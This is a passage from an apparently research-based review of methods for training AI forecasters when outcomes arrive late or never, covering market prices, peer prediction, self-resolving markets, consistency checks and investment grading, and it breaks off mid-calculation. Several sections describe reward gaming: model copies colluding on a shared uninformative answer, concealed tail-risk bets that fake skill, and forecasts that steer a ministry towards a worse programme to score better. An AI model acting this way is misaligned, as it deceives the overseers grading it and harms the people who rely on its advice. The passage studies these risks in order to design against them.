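Some errors enter the chain only once. If the model knows too little about elections, its October forecast will be poor, and the earlier forecasts will repeat that error without adding to it. But a bias that affects every answer can build up along the chain. Arun considers a model that maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for optimism, which can be written as b × p, where p is the model's answer. If the reward is the negative squared error, the model's best answer is b/2 above the value it expects for the target.

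Suppose b is 0.06, so each answer is 3 points too high compared with its target. If the true chance is 55%, the October forecast will be 58%, the September forecast 61% and the August forecast 64%. A direct forecast of the election in August would be only 3 points too high. A chain of 12 monthly forecasts would add 36 points. With the log score, the bias grows exponentially instead of linearly, because each link multiplies a small probability by roughly the same factor.

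Training can correct this kind of bias, since each forecast is higher on average than the next one. A constant error is harder to correct. Suppose the model overestimates the candidate's chances by 10 points in August, September and October. The August and September forecasts match their targets on average, so their rewards don't expose the error. It shows up only when the October forecast is compared with the result, and outcomes are so noisy that detecting it by two standard errors would take about 100 independent elections. Once training has corrected the October forecasts, the September ones will start to look too high, and the August ones will be the last to improve. On a five-year question, the correction has to pass back through 60 monthly forecasts.

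### Two objections to recursive forecasting

Some readers of the proposal ask why developers wouldn't just train on events after the model's knowledge cutoff. For longer horizons, a developer could start with a model trained only on old text and show it newer evidence one date at a time. This is a good objection to the election example, since past events easily cover a three-month horizon and training on them doesn't require a chain of forecasts in which a bias could build up. Recursive forecasting is more clearly useful for questions with horizons longer than past events can cover, but the final outcomes of those questions are also years away.

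Another objection is that a chain of forecasts might give a short-sighted AI system the long-range judgment it lacks. A system that cares only about the near future is appealing for safety because it has little reason to make long-range plans. Each reward still reaches only a month ahead, and answering questions is less dangerous than acting on the answers. But if developers connected the forecasts to a system that chooses actions, the combination could plan years ahead even though the forecaster remained short-sighted.

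### How a prediction market produces a price

Prediction markets supply later forecasts from people and programs other than the model in training. On the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, a Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying a contract for 60 cents. Buying raises the price by using up the cheapest offers, while traders who think the chance is lower push it down by selling. The resulting price is a rough estimate of the event's probability.

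Robin Hanson's market scoring rule turns a proper scoring rule into a market. The market starts with a published probability, and anyone may replace it with a new one. When the event resolves, each trader receives the score of their probability minus the score of the one they replaced. Traders can't change the score of the earlier probability, so an honest report still has the highest expected payment.

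Suppose the market uses 100 dollars times the log score, and a trader changes the probability from 60% to 70%:

If the event happens: $100 × ln(0.7 / 0.6) ≈ $15.42

If it doesn't: $100 × ln(0.3 / 0.4) ≈ −$28.77

A trader who believes 70% has an expected gain of $2.16. The trader can make the same trade by buying 44.2 Yes contracts for $28.77, or about 65 cents each. If the event happens, the contracts pay $44.18, which gives the same profit of $15.42 after rounding. Because each trader takes over the previous trader's score, the market's sponsor pays only the difference between the final and the initial score. That is at most $69 if the market starts at 50%.

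*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hanson's rule as the theory behind Kalshi and Polymarket, although people on those exchanges trade with each other through lists of offers to buy and sell. In both designs, traders who are wrong lose money when the event resolves, which gives them a reason to care about the outcome.

### Price or outcome as the training target

A trainer who rewards a forecast for being close to the market price doesn't have to wait for the outcome and gets a less noisy target. But the model will also learn the market's errors. If prices are randomly too high on some questions and too low on others, training on many questions will average out much of the noise. If they are always too high for unlikely events, the model will learn to overestimate those events. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between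 variance and bias, and list herding and a shortage of willing traders among the reasons prices may be wrong.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, first tested how much it helps to reduce noise in the training targets. He used school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75 and treated each answer as a probability. One version of a small model was trained on the correct number. Another was trained on simulated events, so a problem whose answer was 60 had a 60% chance of giving a target of 100 and otherwise gave 0. A third was rewarded only for the format of its answers. After 512 problems, the model trained on correct numbers was right about 75% of the time, the one trained on simulated events about 65%, and the one rewarded only for format about 67.5%. At this small scale, training on noisy targets gave worse results than training with no information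 about the answer.

He then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Another language model supplied a news summary for each question, and the reward was the log score with the market price in place of the outcome. On the last 128 questions, the smallest model's score improved from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. These scores measure only how well the models matched the prices, so they don't show that the small model predicted the events better.

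Levy also trained models on real outcomes, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. These runs can't be compared fairly with the price-based ones, because they used different questions and the models had to look up their own evidence on Wikipedia. In a note added in October 2026, he says his training algorithm also divided rewards by their standard deviation, and that this weakens the outcome-based results. Dividing this way can make a model overconfident when it trains on outcomes, but not when the target for each question is a fixed price. Larger training runs on outcomes have since worked well, so his results mainly show that a few hundred noisy outcomes are too few to train on.

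*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* explains when each target is better with a simple model of an uncertain event. A spacecraft first goes through a test, which succeeds with probability π. The mission then has a success probability of β after a successful test and α after a failed one. Before the test, the chance of success is:

P = πβ + (1 − π)α

If π is 60%, β is 90% and α is 30%, P is 66%. A price from before the test estimates this 66%, while the outcome is either 0 or 1. For a single mission, the price is usually much closer to the true probability than the outcome is. Over many similar missions, the average outcome approaches 66%, while any constant error in the price remains. A price from after the test is a middle case, because it reflects the test result but not the remaining luck.

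The size of the market's error determines when outcomes become the better guide. If prices are always wrong by B, the average of N independent outcomes has a smaller expected squared error once:

N > P(1 − P) / B²

With P at 66%, this takes about 90 similar events if the market is wrong by 5 points, and about 560 if it is wrong by 2. Prices are therefore most useful for rare kinds of events that have a market. For common kinds, a trainer with enough outcomes should prefer them to prices, because it is hard to beat the market with a model trained only on prices.

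A trainer can also combine the market price with the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting* describes a method from Halawi and colleagues (2024) that accepts any forecast up to 15 points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct. The limit keeps one lucky result from pushing the model all the way to 100%. The trainer can also give less weight to prices from markets with few participants.

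*Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, a blog post that grew out of an Oxford thesis on this kind of training, describes switching from training on market prices to training on outcomes. Training on prices was more stable and quickly improved forecasts on heavily traded questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to other types of question. The post suggests that popular questions attract so much commentary that the model learns to find someone else's forecast online instead of working out its own. Although this evidence comes from practical experience rather than a controlled comparison, it points to a serious problem for long-range training, because few people trade or write about most questions that resolve in five years.

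### Market accuracy and the profits of AI traders

A market price is a useful target only if it is more accurate than the forecasts the model could make without it. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested this in *ForecastGym* on 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that closed within 14 days. Every two days, they saved what web search services returned about each question, so that models could later forecast from the same evidence without seeing the outcome. They withheld the market price from the models. On the 144 questions that had settled, the last market price before the event had an average Brier score of 0.176, while the five models scored from 0.208 to 0.244.

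Combining the models' forecasts with the price didn't help either. A mixture that gave the price 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone. The models nearly matched the market on standard sports bets, but they were much worse on questions about things like album sales and awards. For one album, the search services returned projections of at most 46,000 units in the first week, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000 that week. Some traders evidently had better information than the search services could find, and a model trained on the price would benefit from it.

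Tao and colleagues also simulated trading, betting a dollar each time a model disagreed with the market by more than 5 points and selling at the next update. The models lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar on average. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with real money. Six leading models each started with $10,000 on Kalshi, and after 57 days each had lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where they traded for only about a month, the average loss was 1.1%.

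A model can forecast well and still lose money if it pays too much in fees or bets too much at once. For this reason, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) recommends leaving bet sizes and risk limits to a separate program. But these results make it harder to explain the large profits that some developers of AI forecasters report. According to the Hindustan Times, the start-up FutureSearch gained 6% between June and September 2026 on a Kalshi portfolio that began at $100,000. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

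Both stories describe successful traders, and the second comes from the top of a ranking. In a fair market, every strategy breaks even on average, so the chance of multiplying one's money by 55,000 is at most 1 in 55,000. If a million people tried the boldest possible strategy, about 18 could succeed by luck. Few people gamble that way, and a program that makes hundreds of small bets a week is unlikely to earn that much by luck alone, so the Preseen return is probably evidence of some skill. But it is weak evidence of how a typical AI trader performs. The six models in *Prediction Arena* are better evidence because Zhang and colleagues reported all of them, including the losers.

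A skilled trader can also profit from forecasts that are worse than the market's on average, because they need to find only a few badly priced contracts and can ignore the rest. The models in *ForecastGym* had to forecast every question. The start-ups' systems also do more research than the plain models that Tao and colleagues tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that the trader who made nearly $2 million didn't expect to repeat it, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and others were starting to use similar systems. This suggests that prices are a good training target on ordinary short-term questions, but that a model can still learn where the market goes wrong by training on outcomes.

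### Prices on questions that resolve in years

Most of the evidence for market accuracy comes from questions that resolve soon. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, markets and models generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Markets were the most accurate forecasters shortly before resolution, but some models beat them earlier. A trainer who uses market prices in place of a distant outcome would therefore rely on them when they are least accurate.

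Many long-range questions attract few traders. If the highest offer to buy is 40 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 60, the market gives only a rough estimate of the probability, and one small trade can change the latest price by 20 cents.

The long wait for a payout makes this worse. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵ ≈ 82 cents today. If an event five years away has a 50% chance, a Yes contract and a No contract are each worth 41 cents now. Since the two together normally cost $1, a No contract costs 41 cents only when a Yes contract costs 59. At any Yes price between 41 and 59 cents, traders would do better to leave their money in the bank, so nobody has a financial reason to correct the price.

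This range is about 18 points wide on a five-year question, whatever the probability. For an event with a 2% chance, it runs from under 2 cents to about 19, so the price could be nearly ten times too high without giving anyone a profitable trade. On a two-week question, the range is less than a fifth of a point. An exchange can remove the problem by paying interest on the money traders have committed. A market that settled early on something other than the outcome would also shorten the wait, but its traders would then have a reason to predict that instead.

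Manipulation is a greater danger when few people have a reason to correct the price. In the example of Hanson's rule, someone who believes the true chance is 60% can move the market to 70% at an expected cost of only $2.26. On a question that resolves next week, another trader can earn that amount by moving the price back. Few would bother if they had to wait five years for the money. If a valuable AI system learned from these prices, people could influence it cheaply. The trainer can reduce the risk by averaging prices over several weeks and leaving out markets with little trading.

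Prices also become a less independent check as AI systems do more of the trading. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) studies a theoretical market in which investors combine public records with private observations, such as a visit to a supplier. An investor with a better AI can learn more from the public records, so a private observation changes the investor's forecast and trades less. When advanced AI enters the market and investors retrain their systems, the precision of the new private information in prices falls by about 16%. Prices become more useful to people who can't analyze the records themselves, but less useful to those who can.

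A small test with language models shows a similar pattern. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same company data and a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. When past market returns were available, the newer model changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate. Neither result comes from a prediction market, so the size of the effect in such markets is unknown.

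The model in training and the AI traders may be versions of the same few language models, reading the same news and making the same mistakes. The price would then be close to the model's own forecast, including its errors. Unlike an ordinary evaluator, AI traders would still lose money if they were wrong, but on a five-year question that would happen only after five years. Before using such prices as a reward, the trainer can compare them with forecasts the model made before this training. If the two already agree closely, training on the prices can't teach the model much.

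## Grading against other forecasters when no outcome will come

Later forecasts and market prices are useful targets because an outcome eventually shows who was right. But some outcomes will come too late to help, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and others will never come, such as how much crime a city would have had under a budget it rejected. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) adds a third problem case, forecasts of catastrophes, because nobody expects to collect a reward after one, so a forecaster does best by reporting that the risk is zero.

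Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods that grade forecasters by comparing them with each other when no outcome will come. They are worth using only where nobody can check the truth. Even a small chance of a check is enough for a proper scoring rule to work, because multiplying every expected reward by that chance doesn't change which report has the highest expected reward.

### Rewarding agreement and rewarding information

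The simplest method rewards two forecasters for giving the same answer. Lehmann illustrates its weakness with a game in which two players label a picture and earn points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to earn points by writing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

The same thing happens in forecasting. Suppose many forecasters all start with a 90% estimate that a country's constitution will survive until 2075. Each then reads a different confidential document, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, and is asked to report whether it points to "survives" or "falls". A forecaster whose document points to "falls" lowers their estimate of survival to 69%, but still thinks there is a 62% chance that another forecaster's document points to "survives". If the trainer rewards matching answers, this forecaster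 does best by reporting "survives", and the trainer never learns what the document showed.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) proposed a remedy called peer prediction, in which the trainer rewards each report for how well it predicts another forecaster's report. In the example, the probability that another forecaster reports "survives" is 78% given a "survives" document and 62% given a "falls" document. The trainer therefore treats a report of "survives" as a 78% forecast that the other forecaster will report "survives", treats a report of "falls" as a 62% forecast, and computes the Brier score against the other forecaster's actual report. For a forecaster with the "falls" document, an honest report has an expected score of 0.237 and a false one 0.265. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better by being honest as long as the others are honest.

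But forecasters can do even better if they all report "survives", whatever their documents show. Each then scores 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 for honest forecasters, and the reports contain no information. The trainer also has to know the 90% and the 80% to calculate the forecasts.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, works without this knowledge. Each forecaster gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The forecaster earns a reward for accurate predictions, plus an information score for the answer:

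Information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is the geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. In the example, honest forecasters with a "falls" document predict that 38% will report "falls", and the rest predict 22%. If the constitution is really going to fall, about 80% will report "falls", and the average prediction will be 34%, so this answer scores ln(0.80 / 0.34) ≈ 0.85. A forecaster with a "falls" document doesn't know which case is real, but can average over both:

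| | Constitution survives (69%) | Constitution falls (31%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report "falls" | −0.19 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Report "survives" | 0.07 | −1.17 | −0.31 |

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise these items, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful.

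Lehmann still finds the evidence for such methods sparse and weak, mainly because most of them are too complicated for participants to understand. Their complexity matters less for a model, since reinforcement learning pushes it towards higher rewards whether or not it understands the formula. But training will also push a group of models towards a shared, uninformative answer if that answer gets a higher reward.

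### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method, which divides forecasters with strong records into two teams and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and forecast well, the best way to predict that team's median is to work out the answer themselves.

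The researchers illustrate the main risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each shared answer is stable, because anyone who changed theirs alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will get the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

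Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other team lacks, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are less likely to miss evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%.

A June 2021 experiment tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win money for accuracy against the outcomes, another for closeness to an expert panel, and a third only by lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast,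 the accuracy group did slightly better than the panel group, at −0.61 compared with −0.51.

This is good evidence that people try about as hard to predict experts as to predict events. It is weaker evidence for grading without outcomes, because the experts were 17 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, who were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Lehmann notes that this setup differs from the core idea of two groups predicting each other. A second study used two teams, but its questions were about the effects of Covid-19 policies, and nobody could observe the right answers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the method for long-range questions about threats to humanity.

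### A market that settles on its last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the report of a better-informed forecaster. Their market works as follows:

1. The organiser publishes a starting probability.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier reports, adds some private evidence and reports a new probability.
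3. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability, such as 2%, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
4. The organiser treats the last report as the outcome and pays earlier forecasters for moving the probability towards it.
5. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too little new evidence arrived after their reports.

The payment is Hanson's market scoring rule with the last report, r, in place of the outcome. If a forecaster changes the probability from p to q, then:

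Payment = r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

In a market that pays $100 times this amount, a forecaster who moves the probability from 60% to 70% earns $6.58 if the last report is 80% and loses $2.26 if it is 60%.

If everyone is honest, a forecaster's own probability is also the best prediction of the last report, for the same reason that an honest forecast predicts its own revision. But the last forecaster has seen the earlier reports, so a false one could mislead them. Confident reports that roughly agree score higher than uncertain ones that agree exactly, so a forecaster might exaggerate to pull the last report towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence fades exponentially as later forecasters add their own evidence. With documents that are right 80% of the time, as in the constitution example, their formula implies that a forecaster can't expect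 to gain by misreporting if the last forecaster comes at least six places later.

The proof makes five assumptions:

- The forecasters are rational, care only about their average reward, and know this about each other.
- They start from the same beliefs about the outcome and about what evidence each might receive, and they all know this.
- Different evidence leads to different probabilities, so later forecasters can work out the evidence from the report.
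- The forecasters' evidence is conditionally independent. Once someone knows the outcome, one forecaster's evidence gives no further clue to another's.
- Every forecaster has at least a minimum amount of information, and no single piece of evidence is decisive.

Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, which means nobody can gain by misreporting while everyone else is honest and trusts the earlier reports. In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the starting probability, so nobody improves on the report before theirs and every payment under the formula is zero. In a third, everyone swaps yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these other cases less plausible, but they leave testing the market to later work.

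### Copies of the same model

Copies of a language model violate the independence assumption because they share their training and many of their errors. Suppose a trainer asks two copies for the chance that a fusion plant will supply a national grid by 2045. The conventional estimate is 10%, but careful research would lead to 30%, which is the true chance. The trainer rewards each copy with the negative squared difference between their answers. If both answer 10%, each gets 0, the highest possible reward. If one does the research and answers 30% while the other answers 10%, both get −0.04.

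The copies can settle on 10% without communicating, because they have read the same articles and each can guess what the other will answer. They then get a perfect reward for a worse forecast, since 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and 30% has 0.21. Larger teams don't solve this, because fifty copies that search in the same way will probably all miss the same obscure article.

The self-resolving market gives some protection, because it pays nothing for repeating the previous report. But suppose the market starts at 50%, the first copy moves it to 10%, and the others repeat it. If the market pays $100 times the formula, the first copy earns about $37. A later copy that reports 30% loses about $12 if those after it return to 10%, so copies still do better by reporting the conventional view.

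Shared evidence can also make the last report far too confident. A forecaster that starts at 50% and reads one document that is right 80% of the time should forecast 80%. If ten copies read that same document and report in turn, each treating the earlier reports as independent evidence, the last forecast rises above 99.999%. A trainer can restore some independence by giving each copy different documents or by using models from different developers, although those models still learn from much of the same text.

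### Peer prediction with language models

Despite these problems, peer prediction has had some success with language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a small model, which they call the expert, predict one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The other model's score is the improvement:

Score = log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

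They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they had four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, answer questions on subjects from mathematics to law. They scored the answers by peer prediction and trained the less accurate model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters and the training used no correct answers. Grades from a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

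Unexpectedly, a larger expert gave worse scores. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can often work out the answer alone, so the other model's answer adds little. A trainer should therefore first test the expert on questions with known answers.

The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The researchers suspect that the method works better in science and mathematics because models' starting beliefs differ less in those subjects. If so, political and economic forecasts may be among the harder cases.

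Qiu and colleagues' proof covers only one deceiver. When two or more of four copies were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A smaller expert still scored the honest answers higher when two copies were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

Shared style is another concern. The expert predicts the full text, including the reasoning, so copies of the same model may predict each other's wording well even when they share a mistake. The method also detected deception among models from different families, so similarity can't fully explain the result. But all the questions already had answers, so the experiments don't show how the method would do on forecasts, where every honest copy could be wrong in the same way.

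### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A trainer can also test a single forecaster without any outcome by asking it related questions and checking whether the answers are logically consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by arbitrage, the profit a trader could make from the forecasts whatever happens.

Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and gives its opposite a 60% chance. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. A trader can use Hanson's rule, again with 100 dollars times the log score, to move the first probability to about 45% and the second to about 55%:

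| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from moving the event from 50% to 45% | −$10.65 | +$9.62 |
| Profit from moving its opposite from 60% to 55% | +$11.66 | −$8.61 |
| Total | about +$1 | about +$1 |

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least this large. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks of this kind that they built from real forecasting questions. Another of their ten checks tests whether the chance of P, times the chance of Q if P happens, equals the chance of both. Across the models, inconsistency on this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on real forecasting questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news.

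Those two figures are for the best of the ten checks. For all ten combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. Much of the relationship may exist because better models do better at both tasks.

A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. If an event has a true chance of 10%, a model that gives it 90% and its opposite 10% passes the first check but has an expected Brier score of 0.73. A model that answers 15% and 95% fails the check, yet its forecast of the event has an expected score of 0.09. More checks catch crude tricks such as answering 50% every time, but a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs can pass them all.

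Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with the trader's corrected ones. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but they were not reliably more accurate, nor reliably more consistent on other checks. Rewarding consistency directly could teach a model to make wrong forecasts that agree with each other. Training on real outcomes may work better, since it also made OpenForecaster's long-term forecasts more consistent.

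Consistency checks are more useful for finding errors. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, at least one forecast must be wrong, and the trainer can know this years before the question resolves. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 such checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

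## Investment calls and policy advice

A trainer could grade investment calls and policy advice by the results of the decisions they lead to. But luck affects investment returns so much that several years of profit are weak evidence of skill. Because only the adopted policy produces a result, a model whose forecasts guide the choice can improve its score by steering the government towards the wrong option.

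### How long skill takes to show in returns

Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of that excess return. A fund that beats its benchmark by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The t-statistic is the number of standard errors between the fund's average excess return and zero. After T years, its expected value is:

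t = Sharpe ratio × √T

A t-statistic of 2 is a common minimum for ruling out luck. A fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years of returns before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. Even then, its actual t-statistic has only about an even chance of being that high, because luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

A fund can show its advantage sooner by making more independent calls, but not by measuring returns every day instead of every year, since daily returns are much noisier relative to their average. A call that beats the market by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30, has a Sharpe ratio of 1/6. Nine independent calls a year give a ratio of 0.5, so the fund needs 16 years to make the 144 calls that distinguish its advantage from zero. With 36 calls a year it would need four years. But share prices tend to rise and fall together, so a fund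 with 36 holdings has usually made far fewer than 36 independent calls.

Trainers rarely have even four years. In a given year, a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 69% chance of beating its benchmark, compared with 50% for a fund with no skill. Suppose a trainer tests 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of which have this much skill, and keeps the ones that beat the benchmark in their first year. About 69 skilled versions and 450 unskilled ones will pass, so the share with skill rises only from 10% to 13%.

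### Imitating skill by hiding rare losses

The 16-year calculation assumes that a fund's record shows how risky its strategy is. A fair bet might gain about 11% with probability 0.9 and lose everything otherwise. Someone who makes this bet once a year gains nothing on average, but has a 73% chance (0.9³) of winning three years in a row. The record would then show a total gain of 37% and no volatility, which makes the Sharpe ratio infinite.

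Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, proved that no payment scheme can separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones by their past returns alone. Their earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), explains how an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one. For example, a manager with a $100 million fund who wants to beat the benchmark by 10% could do the following:

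1. Sell contracts that will pay out $110 million in total if share prices fall below a certain level. If the fair chance of such a fall is 1 in 11, buyers will pay $10 million for them.
2. Add the $10 million to the fund, which now holds exactly enough to cover the contracts.
3. If prices stay above the level, keep the $110 million and report a 10% excess return. If they fall below it, pay out everything and close the fund.

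A manager who repeats this every year has a 38.6% chance (1/1.1¹⁰) of surviving ten years with a perfect record. More generally, an unskilled manager can match any series of positive excess returns with a probability of at least 1 divided by the total growth those returns produce. The manager doesn't need to know how anyone earned the original returns.

Foster and Young show that the usual reforms don't solve the problem. In one of their examples, a $100 million fund pays its manager a 20% bonus only at the end of ten years. A manager who fakes a 10% excess return each year still has an expected bonus of $43 million, because the large payment after ten lucky years makes up for the chance of getting nothing. Managers can be made to pay for losses only if they put down a deposit, but a deposit large enough to deter unskilled managers also deters skilled ones, who could earn more by investing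 that money for themselves.

A model in training has no money to deposit and can't refuse to take part, so the trainer can penalize losses as heavily as necessary. If the reward is simply profit or loss, the fair bet has an average reward of zero. But the training period may contain no losses. Suppose the market crashes in one year out of ten, and the trainer uses 16 months of past prices. The chance that those months include no crash is about 87%. Bets against a crash would then earn about 11% a year, more than twice the 5 points that the skilled fund earns. Adding thousands of similar bets from the same months wouldn't help, because a crash would hit them all at once. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, an article in the *Journal of Finance*, also describes luck as especially hard to distinguish from skill when losses are very rare and large.

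A model can learn such a strategy without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever trades were profitable. Foster and Young point out that human managers can also follow one without meaning to deceive, if they mistake a run of luck for skill, and that investors lose just as much.

Foster and Young recommend that skilled managers reveal more about their strategies and risks. Such disclosure is easier with a model, because the trainer can inspect every trade. A separate program could calculate what the portfolio would lose if share prices fell by 30%, and reject any trade that made this loss too large. The model couldn't get around this check with a persuasive rationale, but the check would miss any danger nobody had thought to simulate.

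### Language models as traders

The trading records of language models are too short to reveal ordinary investment skill. The six models in *Prediction Arena* traded on Kalshi for 57 days. A trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 5, ten times that of the fund above, to expect a t-statistic of 2 in that time. Such a ratio is more plausible on a prediction market than in shares, because contracts settle quickly and a trader can make many independent bets. But all six models lost money, so the experiment gives no sign of such skill.

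Other studies test models on different kinds of trading. PolyBench, by Xu and colleagues, simulates trades using historical lists of offers on Polymarket and reports losses for many of the systems it tested. LiveTradeBench uses live market data and measures returns. A trader on a prediction market can compare the result with keeping the cash, but a profit on shares has to be compared with a market index, since even random purchases make money when the whole market rises.

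Xu and colleagues say that returns can't replace proper scores, because returns reflect both the forecast and the decisions based on it. Suppose a trader correctly believes that contracts selling for 50 cents have a 60% chance of paying a dollar. If the trader stakes everything on each of ten independent contracts in turn, the chance of avoiding ruin is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A trainer who rewarded the final balance would usually punish these accurate forecasts.

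A trainer can get a clearer signal by grading the forecasts behind an investment instead of its return. For example, a forecast of whether a chipmaker's revenue will exceed a given figure next quarter can be checked within months, and market sentiment affects the outcome much less than it affects the share price. A proper scoring rule can reward the model based on the probability it gave, and a fixed program can use that probability to decide what to buy. Even accurate forecasts don't guarantee a profit, because the share price may already reflect everything the model knows.

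### When a forecast decides which outcome gets recorded

Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. Programme A has a 50% chance of success, and programme B has a 5% chance. An expert, who could be a person or a model, forecasts both. The ministry adopts the programme with the higher forecast and later pays the expert according to the Brier score on that programme. The expert knows the true chances but can lie about them:

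| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 50% | 1% |
| Forecast for B | 5% | 5% |
| Programme adopted | A | B |
| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 5% |

The expert gets a much better score by lying, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's outcome. Over many such decisions, the record would look perfectly calibrated despite the lies, because about 5% of the adopted programmes would succeed, as the expert forecast, and nobody would test the forecasts of 1%.

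The Brier score is strictly proper only if the forecaster can't affect which event gets scored. An honest forecast has an expected score of q(1 − q), where q is the true chance, and here the expert can choose which q applies. This score is highest when q is 50% and falls towards zero on either side. If both programmes are more likely to succeed than to fail, the better one is also more predictable, so the expert has no reason to lie. If both are more likely to fail, the worse one is more predictable. The incentive to lie is most harmful when a government is choosing between long shots, such as ambitious research projects.

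This incentive appears when people act on a model's forecasts and then train it on the results. Reinforcement learning would then favor answers that make promising but uncertain options look hopeless, even without the model reasoning about why those answers score higher. A model trained only on past decisions wouldn't have this incentive, because its forecasts can't change what a government did years ago.

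Markets have the same problem. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option and the organiser cancels bets on options that nobody adopts. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that these markets don't reward accuracy the way ordinary prediction markets do. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

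If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader can expect a reward for improving the solar forecast. The company ends up with the worse investment because the trader could earn a reward only by correcting the solar forecast.

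### Repairs and their price

Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts of every option can be the best strategy in a decision market only if every option has some chance of adoption. The decision maker has to choose partly at random and divide the score by the probability of the option it chose. Suppose the ministry adopts the programme with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The expert's expected penalties are then:

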